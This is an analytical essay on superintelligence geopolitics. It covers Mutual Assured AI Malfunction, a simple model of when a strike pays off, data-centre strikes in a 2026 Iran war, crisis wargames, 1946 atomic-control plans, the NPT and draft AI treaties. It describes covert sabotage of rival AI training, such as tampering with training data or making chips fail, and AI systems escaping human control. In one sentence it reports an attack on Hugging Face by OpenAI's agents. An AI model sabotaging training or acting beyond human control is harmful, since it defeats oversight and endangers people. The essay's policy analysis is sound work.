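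Governments have also considered such strikes and decided against them. American officials seriously discussed crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Thirty years later the Clinton administration drew up plans to bomb a North Korean reactor site and chose to negotiate, partly because a war could have devastated South Korea. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons, and none could harm their attackers nearly as much as the United States and China could harm each other.

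### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the United States and China would nevertheless attack each other's AI projects if the stakes were high enough. Dan Hendrycks runs a research non-profit, Eric Schmidt once headed Google, and Alexandr Wang founded a company that prepares training data.

Their argument starts from what a rival would fear. A superintelligence could speed up all military research and might soon produce weapons that cancelled out a nuclear arsenal, for example by tracking every submarine that carries missiles. The country that built it could dictate terms to everyone else if it kept control, and the AI itself could endanger every country if it didn't, so a rival would be in danger either way. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that promises of peaceful intent would not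 help much, because Russia, for example, would have no reason to trust American assurances.

So the rival would act early, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect its attacks to become increasingly open. It would begin by spying, for instance by hacking a laboratory's internal messages or its employees' phones. If it found something alarming, it would move to covert sabotage. An insider could tamper with the training data, or hackers could make chips fail more often. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, so the developer might never discover the sabotage. Next would come open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then missiles or bombs, and finally wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary.

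*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a standoff it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each power holds back from a bid for dominance because it expects its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. The paper argues that this is already the default situation between the AI powers, but that governments would have to work to keep it stable. They would need to tell each other which projects they would attack, and to have enough information, from spies or inspectors, to distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that runs a chatbot. They would also leave their data centres open to attack, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable. Building the largest sites far from cities would reduce the number of people an attack might kill.

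The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side holds back because the other could still retaliate. MAD deters the use of weapons that both sides already have, whereas MAIM would deter the development of superintelligence, because once a rival had it, it might be too late to respond. A government under nuclear attack knows it is being attacked, but under MAIM it would have to decide whether an unfinished project was dangerous enough to justify attacking first.

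In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made MAD work, including an unmistakable red line, clear warning of an attack, certainty about who launched it, and near-certainty that retaliation would succeed. They think MAIM clearly lacks four of the seven and may lack the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard, because a government that sabotages a project isn't retaliating, and the fear of sabotage can deter a developer even if nobody could prove who did it. They compare MAIM instead with American efforts to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons. That comparison is better but less reassuring, because the campaign against Iran has involved a computer worm, killings of scientists and two wars, while the two superpowers never used nuclear weapons on each other.

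### When a strike would look worthwhile

A simple model shows what a government would have to believe before it attacked. It strikes if

q × p × L > C

where q is the chance that the rival's project will otherwise succeed, p is the chance that a strike stops it, L is the loss the government fears if the project succeeds, and C is the cost of striking, including retaliation. Suppose that q is 0.3, p is 0.5, L is 100 and C is 10. The expected benefit of a strike is 15, so the government strikes. If the rival spreads its chips over many sites and p falls to 0.2, the benefit is only 6 and the government holds back. These numbers are invented, and fairly small changes in what leaders believe can reverse the decision.

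| What leaders believe | Benefit (q × p × L) | Cost (C) | Strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 15 | 10 | Yes |
| The rival has dispersed its chips (p = 0.2) | 6 | 10 | No |
| The project will probably fail anyway (q = 0.1) | 5 | 10 | No |
| A rival's lead would hurt but not be decisive (L = 40) | 6 | 10 | No |
| There is also a 2% risk of a nuclear war that costs 1,000 | 15 | 30 | No |
| The chips are dispersed, but defeat would mean ruin (p = 0.2, L = 1,000) | 60 | 10 | Yes |

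The size of L is probably the hardest thing to agree on. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that superintelligence would bring world domination. They estimate that China is only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal a leading model, and they expect that nuclear powers can protect enough of their weapons to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a short lead could become a huge one if AI systems took over AI research and sped it up. Two governments with the same intelligence reports could make opposite decisions because they disagree about the size of L.

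In the model, a strike either stops the project or fails, but strikes on nuclear sites have more often caused a delay. If each strike delays the project by a year and the government needs five years, it incurs C five times. That comes to 50 in the starting case, more than the 30 it could gain if every strike worked. A one-year delay might be enough, though, for an attacker whose own project is only six months behind.

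The threat of a strike may not deter a developer, even if the strike would be worthwhile for the attacker. Suppose that the developer has the same 30% chance of success, stands to gain 100, and would lose 8 in total on the project and any damage from a strike. If it expects a strike that has a probability p of stopping the project, it gives up only when 30 × (1 − p) is less than 8, so p must be above 73%. But the attacker finds a strike worthwhile whenever p is above 33%. If p is between those two values, the developer carries on and the attacker strikes.

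In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) make the related objection that a developer has little reason to halt its project, because it would lose about as much by halting as by being attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats would still be useful. The developer would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and it might choose less alarming methods. If it ignored repeated warnings and small attacks, other governments would at least know what it intended. These effects might slow a race, but that is a more modest claim than saying MAIM would keep the peace.

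### Seeing a rival's progress and drawing a line

Governments can easily misjudge a rival's progress. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, describes two possible errors. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and needlessly sabotage it. They might also miss a new algorithm that put China ahead, because satellites can detect data centres but not algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025.

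Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if most large projects were harmless. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 projects in every 1,000 are real bids for superintelligence, and that spies recognise 90% of these but also raise the alarm over 10% of the others. They would report 45 real bids and 95 harmless projects, so a government that acted on every report would be wrong roughly two times out of three. A government that waited for better evidence would make fewer such mistakes, but the AI Frontiers commentary warns that it might not dare to wait if it thought its rival was also considering a strike.

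Hendrycks and Khoja accept that these dangers exist but blame them on the race itself. They argue that governments would spy on each other and panic even without MAIM, and that agreed inspections would make mistakes less likely. This is partly convincing, but they also want international norms to become more accepting of sabotage in self-defence. A government that regards sabotage as legitimate will probably be quicker to use it on weak evidence.

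*Refining MAIM* (2025), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that inspections may also be hard to obtain through threats. A government is supposed to threaten sabotage to make its rival accept inspectors. But without inspectors it can't tell whether the rival has crossed the line, so it can't credibly threaten to punish the rival for crossing it. It would have to threaten other targets, such as ordinary data centres, which is closer to blackmail.

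It is also hard to set a red line for an attack. The main one Hendrycks and colleagues propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research with no humans involved. They calculate that if this made research ten times as fast, a decade of progress would take a year. MIRI objects that developers will reach this point in small steps, none of them big enough to justify an attack. It also thinks that a line so close to superintelligence leaves very little time to respond. One critic whom Hendrycks and Khoja cite thinks the whole process could take days or weeks, but they say it takes months or years in most projections.

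Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a red line can be vague and still work. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has shut down the American power grid. However, everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas no single moment marks when AI systems have taken over research. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves note that the red line would also forbid what most frontier AI companies are openly trying to do.

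MIRI would prefer to draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals could monitor these far more easily. But a line drawn there would also delay many harmless and useful applications of AI.

### Scattered chips and copied weights

An attack on AI chips would often only slow the work. In the earlier example, a developer trains a model on 160,000 chips for 90 days. If sabotage destroyed 11% of the chips, about the share of centrifuges that Stuxnet damaged, training would take 101 days. If it destroyed half, training would take 180 days. This assumes that the surviving chips can work together and that the developer has saved a recent copy of the weights. Developers save copies routinely because chips fail anyway, and MIRI expects that engineers would go back to an earlier version if they noticed that sabotage had damaged a model.

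A finished model would be even harder to destroy, because an attacker would have to find every copy of its weights, or destroy so many chips that the developer couldn't make much use of it.

Wildeford and Delaney expect developers to make attacks harder by spreading training over many sites or moving it underground. Adapting this way would be much easier than it was for Iraq, which had to switch to a different method of making bomb material after the attack on Osirak. An AI developer could use the same chips and methods at a new site.

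Hendrycks and colleagues reply that protection would be extremely slow and expensive. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Rivals could sabotage it during construction. A government that accepted this delay would fall behind competitors that built above ground, so the threat of attack would slow it down even if no attack came.

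This reply is fairly strong for the largest training runs of the next few years, which need huge sites that are easy to find. It weakens as the compute needed for a given model falls, because an attacker might then have to find a few thousand chips among thousands of ordinary data centres. In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM suggests that governments could agree to keep their chips concentrated so that all sides stay vulnerable. But Hendrycks and colleagues claim that one advantage of MAIM is that it can start without an agreement between rivals.

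MAIM also conflicts with efforts to protect models from theft. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that laboratories would need security good enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage them. They would have to stay at about level 3 of RAND's five-level security scale on purpose.

### The risk of nuclear escalation

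A strike between nuclear powers could start a nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A missile attack on an American data centre would be a greater provocation. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. If American leaders expected this, they would not take a Chinese threat to strike seriously.

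The escalation ladder is meant to solve this problem by starting with attacks that are easier to tolerate. But the steps that carry the least risk of war are also the least likely to stop a project. Spying alone doesn't stop one, and covert sabotage may delay the developer by only a few weeks.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance can count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. The RAND commentary calls the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". The legal argument probably matters less than how the attack looks to the country attacked. If Americans thought they were building a commercial product, they would see a strike on it as unprovoked, even if Beijing had warned them beforehand. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high both in a world that relies on threats of sabotage and in one where the United States races for dominance.

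### Data centres in the 2026 war with Iran

The war that began in February 2026 was the first in which an attacker is known to have hit a giant cloud company's data centres. On 1 March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a third site, in Bahrain, when it landed nearby. Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). The company divides its data centres in the Emirates into three zones so that two can take over if one fails, but the attack disabled two at once. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that several large banks and a delivery service had problems.

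Iran doesn't appear to have been trying to stop anyone's AI development. Its Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because it ran work for the American military, and Amazon declined to comment. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) describes the attacks as part of a wider strategy of responding to military force by inflicting economic damage, in which Iran also fired at refineries and tourist attractions. Although the headline refers to "AI data centers", the Amazon sites provided general cloud computing, and there is no sign that anyone was training a frontier model there.

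TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reported that Iran claimed in July to have hit Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles. The claim came from the Revolutionary Guards and state-linked media, so it needs independent confirmation.

The strike closest to an attack on AI was one against Iran. According to Iranian media quoted by A News, an American-Israeli strike on 5 April hit a data centre at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran that supported Iran's national AI platform and thousands of other digital services. Shafaqna's *Sharif University damaged in US-Israeli attacks on Iran* calls it the main hub for the country's AI services.

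But neither report gives an American or Israeli reason for the strike, and there are other possible explanations. The European Union had sanctioned the university years earlier over links to Iran's military and nuclear work. An Iranian official later said the attacks had damaged 44 scientific and higher-education centres, according to *US-Israeli attacks damage 44 Iranian scientific centers* (2026) by Press TV, a state media outlet. If that count is right, Sharif was one target among many. Iran was also far from the AI frontier, so fear of an Iranian superintelligence is an unlikely motive.

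The attacks on Amazon support one part of the case for MAIM by showing that the fences and guards around a large data centre can't stop a drone, and that repairs can take a long time. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reports that Amazon sites in the Emirates and Bahrain were still offline in mid-September. However, the disruption in March stayed local, and Amazon told customers to move their work to other regions. An AI developer with enough spare chips elsewhere could also move its work. The attacks provide little evidence about escalation, because Iran was already at war and the sites were not on American soil.

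### What people did in crisis exercises

No government has yet faced a rival close to building superintelligence, so researchers have simulated the situation in games. RAND's team had run 52 sessions based on nine scenarios by the time Girven described the project. Each session lasted about two hours, and the players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions of a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which players advised an imaginary American president. They first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion to build AI with human-level general abilities within 12 months. Then an American company announced that it had already built such AI and asked the government for help.

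The players disagreed over what being first would be worth, which in terms of the model is a disagreement about L. Those who thought it would bring a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive responses, even at some risk to stability between the two countries, and were willing to bypass the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about AI safety were more willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. Many of the suggestions were peaceful, such as more investment, looser energy rules and access to government data. RAND's summary does not list a strike on China's project among the suggestions.

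In two other exercises that MIRI describes, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. MIRI's writer had never seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even bombing stopped AI development altogether. This matches the middle range of the model, where one side finds it worthwhile to attack and the other finds it worthwhile to continue. The evidence is weak because the sample was small, as MIRI concedes, and players don't have to live with the consequences of a war.

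### Making a strike less attractive

Some RAND researchers would rather reduce the reasons to strike than rely on threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry more resilient, so that an attack would achieve less. The idea comes from the Cold War, when each superpower worried less about a surprise attack once it knew that enough of its weapons would survive. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances.

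In the model, resilience lowers p, the chance that a strike succeeds. MAIM depends on a high p to deter racing, so it is hard to combine with resilience. If a government buried its data centres to protect them from attack, its rival could take this as proof of a bid for dominance.

Resilience also does not reassure a country that fears what its rival will do after winning. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that preventive war is especially likely if a country can't make a believable promise not to use its AI to dominate others. A believable promise would lower L and weaken the reason to strike, however vulnerable the data centres were. But to make its promise believable, the country would have to accept limits that its rivals could check, and keep to them after taking the lead.

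## Writing terms that rival states would accept

Rivals will believe a country's promise not to dominate them only if they can check it and know what will happen if the country breaks it. The drafters of a treaty containing that promise must decide who gives up what, in what order, who gains, and who punishes violators. Governments failed to agree on these points for atomic energy in 1946. In 1968 many of them signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which settled these points very differently from the 1946 proposals.

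### Three plans for atomic energy

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission to study how to control nuclear technology. The US State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson, one of its senior officials, to prepare an American proposal. David Lilienthal, who ran a government power agency, led the committee's expert panel. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote most of the panel's report, which came out in March.

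The Acheson–Lilienthal Report assumed that inspections alone would fail. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and do all the work that could lead to bombs. Countries could still run power stations on fuel supplied by the authority. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that none would have a big head start if the system collapsed. A history by Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that the plan relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

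Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out two weaknesses. The scientists hoped to treat reactor fuel so that nobody could easily use it in a bomb, which turned out to be impossible. They also didn't say what would happen to the bombs the United States already had. The omission was probably deliberate, because some Americans wanted to destroy the bombs and others wanted the UN to have them.

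Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan at the UN, made it much tougher. He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and no country could veto the punishment in the Security Council. He also wanted the plan to begin with a survey of each country's uranium. Five days after Baruch's speech in June, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying all existing ones within three months.

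| Choice | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives up what | All countries give up dangerous nuclear work, the United States its monopoly | The same, but private firms may mine and refine uranium | The United States gives up its bombs, and nobody may build any |
| In what order | The authority first, then American plants and material in stages | A survey of uranium first, American bombs late | Bombs within three months |
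| Who gains | Everyone, through shared research and fuel | The same, but the United States risks less | Mainly countries without the bomb |
| Who punishes | Nobody automatically | The UN, with no veto | Each country under its own laws, with the veto kept |

Under the order of steps the Americans proposed, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to surveyors while the United States still had its bombs. If the agreement had then broken down, the Americans would have known much more about Soviet mines and factories and given up almost nothing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have walked away halfway through with little loss.

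The Soviet order would have left the United States exposed, because the Americans would have had to destroy their only advantage within three months, before anyone knew whether inspections worked. The Soviet Union had a secret bomb programme at the time and could have continued it.

Smaller steps reduce this exposure. Suppose a completed agreement leaves each side 30 better off overall, but each has to give up something worth 100. A side that gives up everything first loses 100 if its rival backs out, so it should refuse if it puts the chance of that above 23%. If the two sides take turns giving up a tenth at a time, neither is ever more than 10 behind, and the deal is worth the risk unless the chance of the rival backing out is above 75%.

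Some concessions can't be split up this way or taken back. After surveyors had learned where its mines were, the Soviet Union couldn't have made the locations secret again. Under an AI treaty, governments could shut down chips one rack at a time, but a laboratory couldn't take back a training method it had revealed to inspectors.

On 30 December 1946 the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The margin meant little because the plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which could also veto it in the Security Council.

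### Why the 1946 plans failed

According to Hatz's summary of *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* (2025), Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND blame the terms, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to lock in America's lead.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. The two governments expected different things from the talks, had conflicting interests around the world, and had trusted each other less and less since early 1945. By mid-1946 the Truman administration had given up hope of agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. The Soviet Union also wanted propaganda, along with information about the American programme.

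ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, offers a more general explanation in *Cold War to Code War*. It argues that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would be in humanity's interest. The group wants treaties designed to make giving up sovereignty politically easier.

The explanations are compatible, but they have different implications for AI. If the terms were the problem, better drafting might have saved the plan. The evidence fits Zaidi and Dafoe's account better. In August 1945, ten months before he saw Baruch's terms, Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and probably no American offer would have persuaded him to stop. Still, terms that looked unfair gave both governments an easy excuse to refuse.

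Baruch also spent much of his effort trying to abolish the Security Council veto, which Acheson and Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, saw would change little. If a country broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, even by going to war, whatever the Council decided. But Baruch had told the American public that abolishing the veto was crucial, which made it hard for him to compromise.

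### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty won acceptance

By the mid-1960s each superpower could destroy the other's cities, and neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The Soviet Union was especially worried about West Germany. The United States dropped its plan for a nuclear-armed fleet that its European allies would help run, which removed the main obstacle to a treaty. The two governments presented identical drafts in August 1967.

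Boudreaux and colleagues think this shared vulnerability made the NPT possible. The superpowers could agree because they were mostly asking other countries to give something up.

| Group | What it gave up | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Soviet Union and Britain | The right to pass weapons to others, and a promise to negotiate disarmament | Fewer new nuclear rivals, while keeping their own weapons |
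| Allies such as West Germany and Japan | Weapons of their own, and freedom from inspection | Assurance about their neighbours, civilian nuclear trade, and continued American protection |
| Countries outside the alliances, such as Mexico | The same | Assurance about their neighbours, help with nuclear power, and the promise of disarmament |

The countries without nuclear weapons bargained hard over the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and got a disarmament promise written into it, along with a conference every five years to review progress. They limited its initial term to 25 years, and the parties made it permanent in 1995. West German and Italian companies feared that inspections would put them at a disadvantage against American competitors, so in December 1967 President Johnson offered to let inspectors into American civilian plants too. AI companies will have the same worry about any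 treaty that sends inspectors to them but not to their competitors.

The order of steps favoured the nuclear powers, because other countries had to accept inspections soon after joining, while disarmament had no deadline. This still causes resentment. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed country has joined it.

Some countries refused the bargain. India called it discriminatory and tested a nuclear device in 1974. South Africa built six bombs outside the treaty, then dismantled them and joined in 1991. France and China did not join until 1992. Members can leave with three months' notice if they decide that extraordinary events have endangered their supreme interests. North Korea used this clause in 2003.

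The NPT has helped keep the number of nuclear powers far below Kennedy's estimate, although American protection and the cost of a bomb programme probably contributed too. Its success is more relevant to keeping advanced AI from third countries than to whether the United States and China would limit themselves. Boudreaux and colleagues think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what "AI stability" means and see a benefit in restraint.

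### Four drafts for AI

The main AI proposals make the same four choices as the nuclear plans.

| Draft | Who gives up what | In what order | Who gains | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An IAEA for AI with a Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Members regulate frontier training and accept monitoring | A chip registry, then audits, then controls built into chips | Members, through access to the best chips | Chip exporters, by stopping sales |
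| Chips for Peace (O'Keefe) | Members regulate frontier AI and share its benefits | The United States and its allies lead | Members, and countries that share the benefits | Members, by withholding chips and other inputs |
| Draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Everyone gives up large training runs and some research | The United States and China lead a coalition | Everyone, if the danger is real | Members, with force as a last resort |
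| Ban on superintelligence (Miotti) | Everyone gives up superintelligence but keeps other AI | Agreements between pairs of countries, then a worldwide ban | Everyone, if the danger is real | Members, through sanctions and export controls |

Under Belfield's proposal, a country could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had confirmed that the country regulated frontier training properly. If it stopped complying, exporters would cut off its supply until it complied again. The scheme needs the active support of only five exporters: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield expects the threat to work because chips go out of date too quickly for a country to rely on a stockpile.

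He thinks China would probably stay out because of its rivalry with the United States, its anger over chip controls, and American fears of espionage. He also expects the objection that people have long made to the NPT, that it unfairly divides the world into countries that may have a technology and countries that may not. Importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent this. He answers that export controls already shut some countries out, and that his agreement would at least give them a way back in. That is a reasonable answer for a country that wants American chips, but a weaker one for China, which was holding back imports of Nvidia's H200 in late 2026 to favour its own chipmakers.

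Cullen O'Keefe based his *Chips for Peace* (2024) on Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. Member countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and jointly deny essential inputs to countries that didn't join. Sharing benefits makes the bargain more attractive to poorer countries than Belfield's offer of chips alone. But Atoms for Peace shows the danger of sharing too much. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States.

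MIRI's draft is much stricter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Meta used 38 times that much to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to be at a monitored site, and 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the training limit. Countries could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

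Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, wants a ban limited to superintelligence. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, he proposes that each member prevent its development at home under a "trust but verify" system. Members would also use sanctions, export controls and intelligence cooperation against outsiders who try to build it. He wants the treaty soon because better algorithms and smaller chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years.

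The idea had reached legislatures by September 2026, when *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills in Britain and the United States. The British bill, from the MP Alex Sobel, would also commit the government to seeking an international ban, according to Miotti in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. Neither government had adopted the policy.

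Countries would give up less under Miotti's ban than under MIRI's limit on computing power, since they could keep developing AI for defence and business. But inspectors could apply MIRI's limit more easily, because they can measure computing power before training starts, while nobody knows in advance exactly which model would be a superintelligence. Governments will object to a low limit because they would lose useful AI, but a developer may cross a high one before anyone notices.

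Hatz also describes a looser model, "NPT+", by Emery-Xu and colleagues. It would let advanced AI spread to a limited extent, set rules for its use, and share the benefits. This would need less intrusive monitoring, but it would do little to reassure anyone who thinks that merely building a superintelligence is dangerous.

Any equal limit would affect the leading countries differently. If the United States and China both stopped training larger models, the United States would keep its better models and about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power. Beijing could see this as a repeat of Baruch's plan. If the limit let China catch up first, Washington would give up its lead in return for a promise, which it refused to do in 1946.

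### Why AI may be harder to negotiate over

AI already has enormous civilian value. In 1946 hardly anyone depended on atomic energy, so an international authority could have taken it over without closing many businesses. A strict limit on AI would affect products that people use and others that investors have funded. Zaidi and Dafoe add that a nuclear arsenal gains little military value once it is big enough to survive an attack and strike back. AI has no obvious threshold of this kind, so a government can always see an advantage in having more.

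*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) suggests matching the rules to the kind of AI. Systems that pose little risk could have rules like those for the internet, while those that are easy to obtain but very dangerous might need rules closer to those for genetic engineering. A treaty that exempted most AI would be much easier for rival states to accept, but the drafters would still have to agree on which systems it covered.

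An AI treaty would also require the US government to restrict private companies' property, whereas in 1946 it could offer to hand over its own plants. Companies can block inspections they dislike. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectorate, and Belfield notes that American drug companies lobbied against inspections under it in the 1990s because they feared for their trade secrets.

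AI has also caused no disaster comparable to Hiroshima. Governments took radical plans seriously in 1946 partly because everyone had seen, at the end of a terrible war, what one bomb could do. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 alarmed specialists, but it isn't known to have physically hurt anyone. Even a shared shock may not be enough to produce an agreement, since the 1946 talks began ten months after Hiroshima and still failed.

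People also disagree about whether superintelligence is dangerous. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, argues that advanced AI is much more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. An AI that could design a deadly virus might also help develop a vaccine, and slowing AI down could leave people without help against asteroids or climate change. The reply supports domestic regulation in which governments test and approve the most powerful systems, but it gives no reason for a country to accept limits on its own strength.

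In some ways, AI is easier to negotiate over than nuclear weapons were in the 1940s. Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021 that the great powers knew more about each other than they did then and that their interests were less directly opposed. US-Chinese relations have worsened since 2021, but the two economies are still far more connected than the American and Soviet economies ever were. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* contains conflicting views on where the greatest risks lie, and some contributors consider traditional arms control a poor fit and propose new kinds of agreement.

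### Could a shared fear of losing control help?

A government has little reason to fear that its own nuclear weapons will turn against it, but a superintelligence it built could. Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, accepts that military powers are tempted to use superintelligence to gain a decisive advantage, but argues that they could lose control of their own military systems, which no nation wants. Miotti makes the same argument for a ban. If they are right, each country would have a selfish reason to stop, even if it expected to win the race.

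The strength of that reason depends on the country's position. Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 to a country, losing it is worth −100, an AI that nobody can control is worth −1,000 to every country, and a ban that both sides keep is worth 0. Two equally matched rivals would each average 0 from racing if there were no risk of losing control, so any such risk should make them prefer the ban.

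A country with an 80% chance of winning expects to gain 60 from a race in which the winner keeps control. It should prefer the ban only if it thinks the chance of losing control is above about 6%. If the ban also deprives each country of civilian benefits worth 30, that threshold rises to about 8.5% for the leader and 3% for equal rivals. The figures are made up, but they show why a country that is far ahead needs more convincing. They also fit Boudreaux and colleagues' view of the NPT, which the superpowers negotiated only after the Soviet Union had become a serious nuclear rival.

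The argument also depends on leaders believing in the danger. A government that puts the chance of losing control at 1% would keep racing even if its rival put it at 20%. Jay Clayton, who leads American policy on superintelligence, rejects a pause, so the fear isn't yet strong enough to decide policy in Washington. Even a frightened government would want proof that its rival had stopped too, because stopping alone does little to reduce the danger if the rival builds the system anyway.

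Governments could start with risks that they all want to avoid. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, the former OpenAI policy researcher Brundage thinks most governments would agree that AI should not escape control or make biological weapons easy to build. He suggests negotiating minimum safety and security standards and checking that everyone with large amounts of computing power meets them. Each country would then know that its rivals were taking basic precautions, even if they kept competing. This would be much less demanding than a ban, but it would also do less to stop a race towards superintelligence.

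### What happened when Iran and North Korea broke the rules

The IAEA can only report a violation to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless one of its five permanent members blocks them.

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed two nuclear sites that Iran had not declared. Inspectors confirmed over the following year that Iran had hidden nuclear work for almost two decades. Britain, France and Germany tried to negotiate, and the IAEA's board didn't formally find Iran in violation until September 2005. The Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006, after Iran had begun enriching uranium.

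North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. They soon found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. When they asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The Security Council asked it to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. That deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium. The council imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme only after North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006.

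| Step | Iran | North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| First public or technical evidence | August 2002 | 1992 |
| IAEA board finds a violation | September 2005 | April 1993 |
| Board reports it to the Security Council | February 2006 | April 1993 |
| First UN sanctions over the nuclear programme | December 2006 | October 2006 |
| Time from evidence to sanctions | Over 4 years | About 14 years |

Some of this time was spent on diplomacy that was worth trying. The 1994 deal stopped North Korea's plutonium production for eight years. But an AI treaty couldn't allow such delays. If the compute needed for a given model falls threefold a year, the model in the earlier example that needed 160,000 chips would need only about 2,000 after four years.

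Sanctions did help bring about an agreement with Iran. In July 2015 Iran accepted tight limits on enrichment and much closer inspection in exchange for sanctions relief. The limits lengthened its breakout time from two or three months to about a year. The drafters also solved Baruch's problem with the veto by letting any major party to the deal bring back the UN sanctions without any other country being able to block the move.

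The United States left the deal in 2018, although inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to it, and Iran began breaking the limits the following year. Britain, France and Germany used the veto-proof clause in August 2025, and the sanctions officially returned a month later. Russia and China refused to recognise them, so Wallace had been right that powerful countries would do as they liked whatever the voting rules were.

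Writing in June 2025, while Israel was bombing Iran, Brundage points out that war broke out even though inspectors had access to Iran and hardly anyone doubted their main findings. Knowing that a country has broken the rules, or is getting close to a bomb, doesn't settle what others should do. The United States and Israel even disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, which inspectors can't easily determine. In AI, inspectors might know where every large data centre is but not whether a company had switched off a safety feature that was slowing its research.

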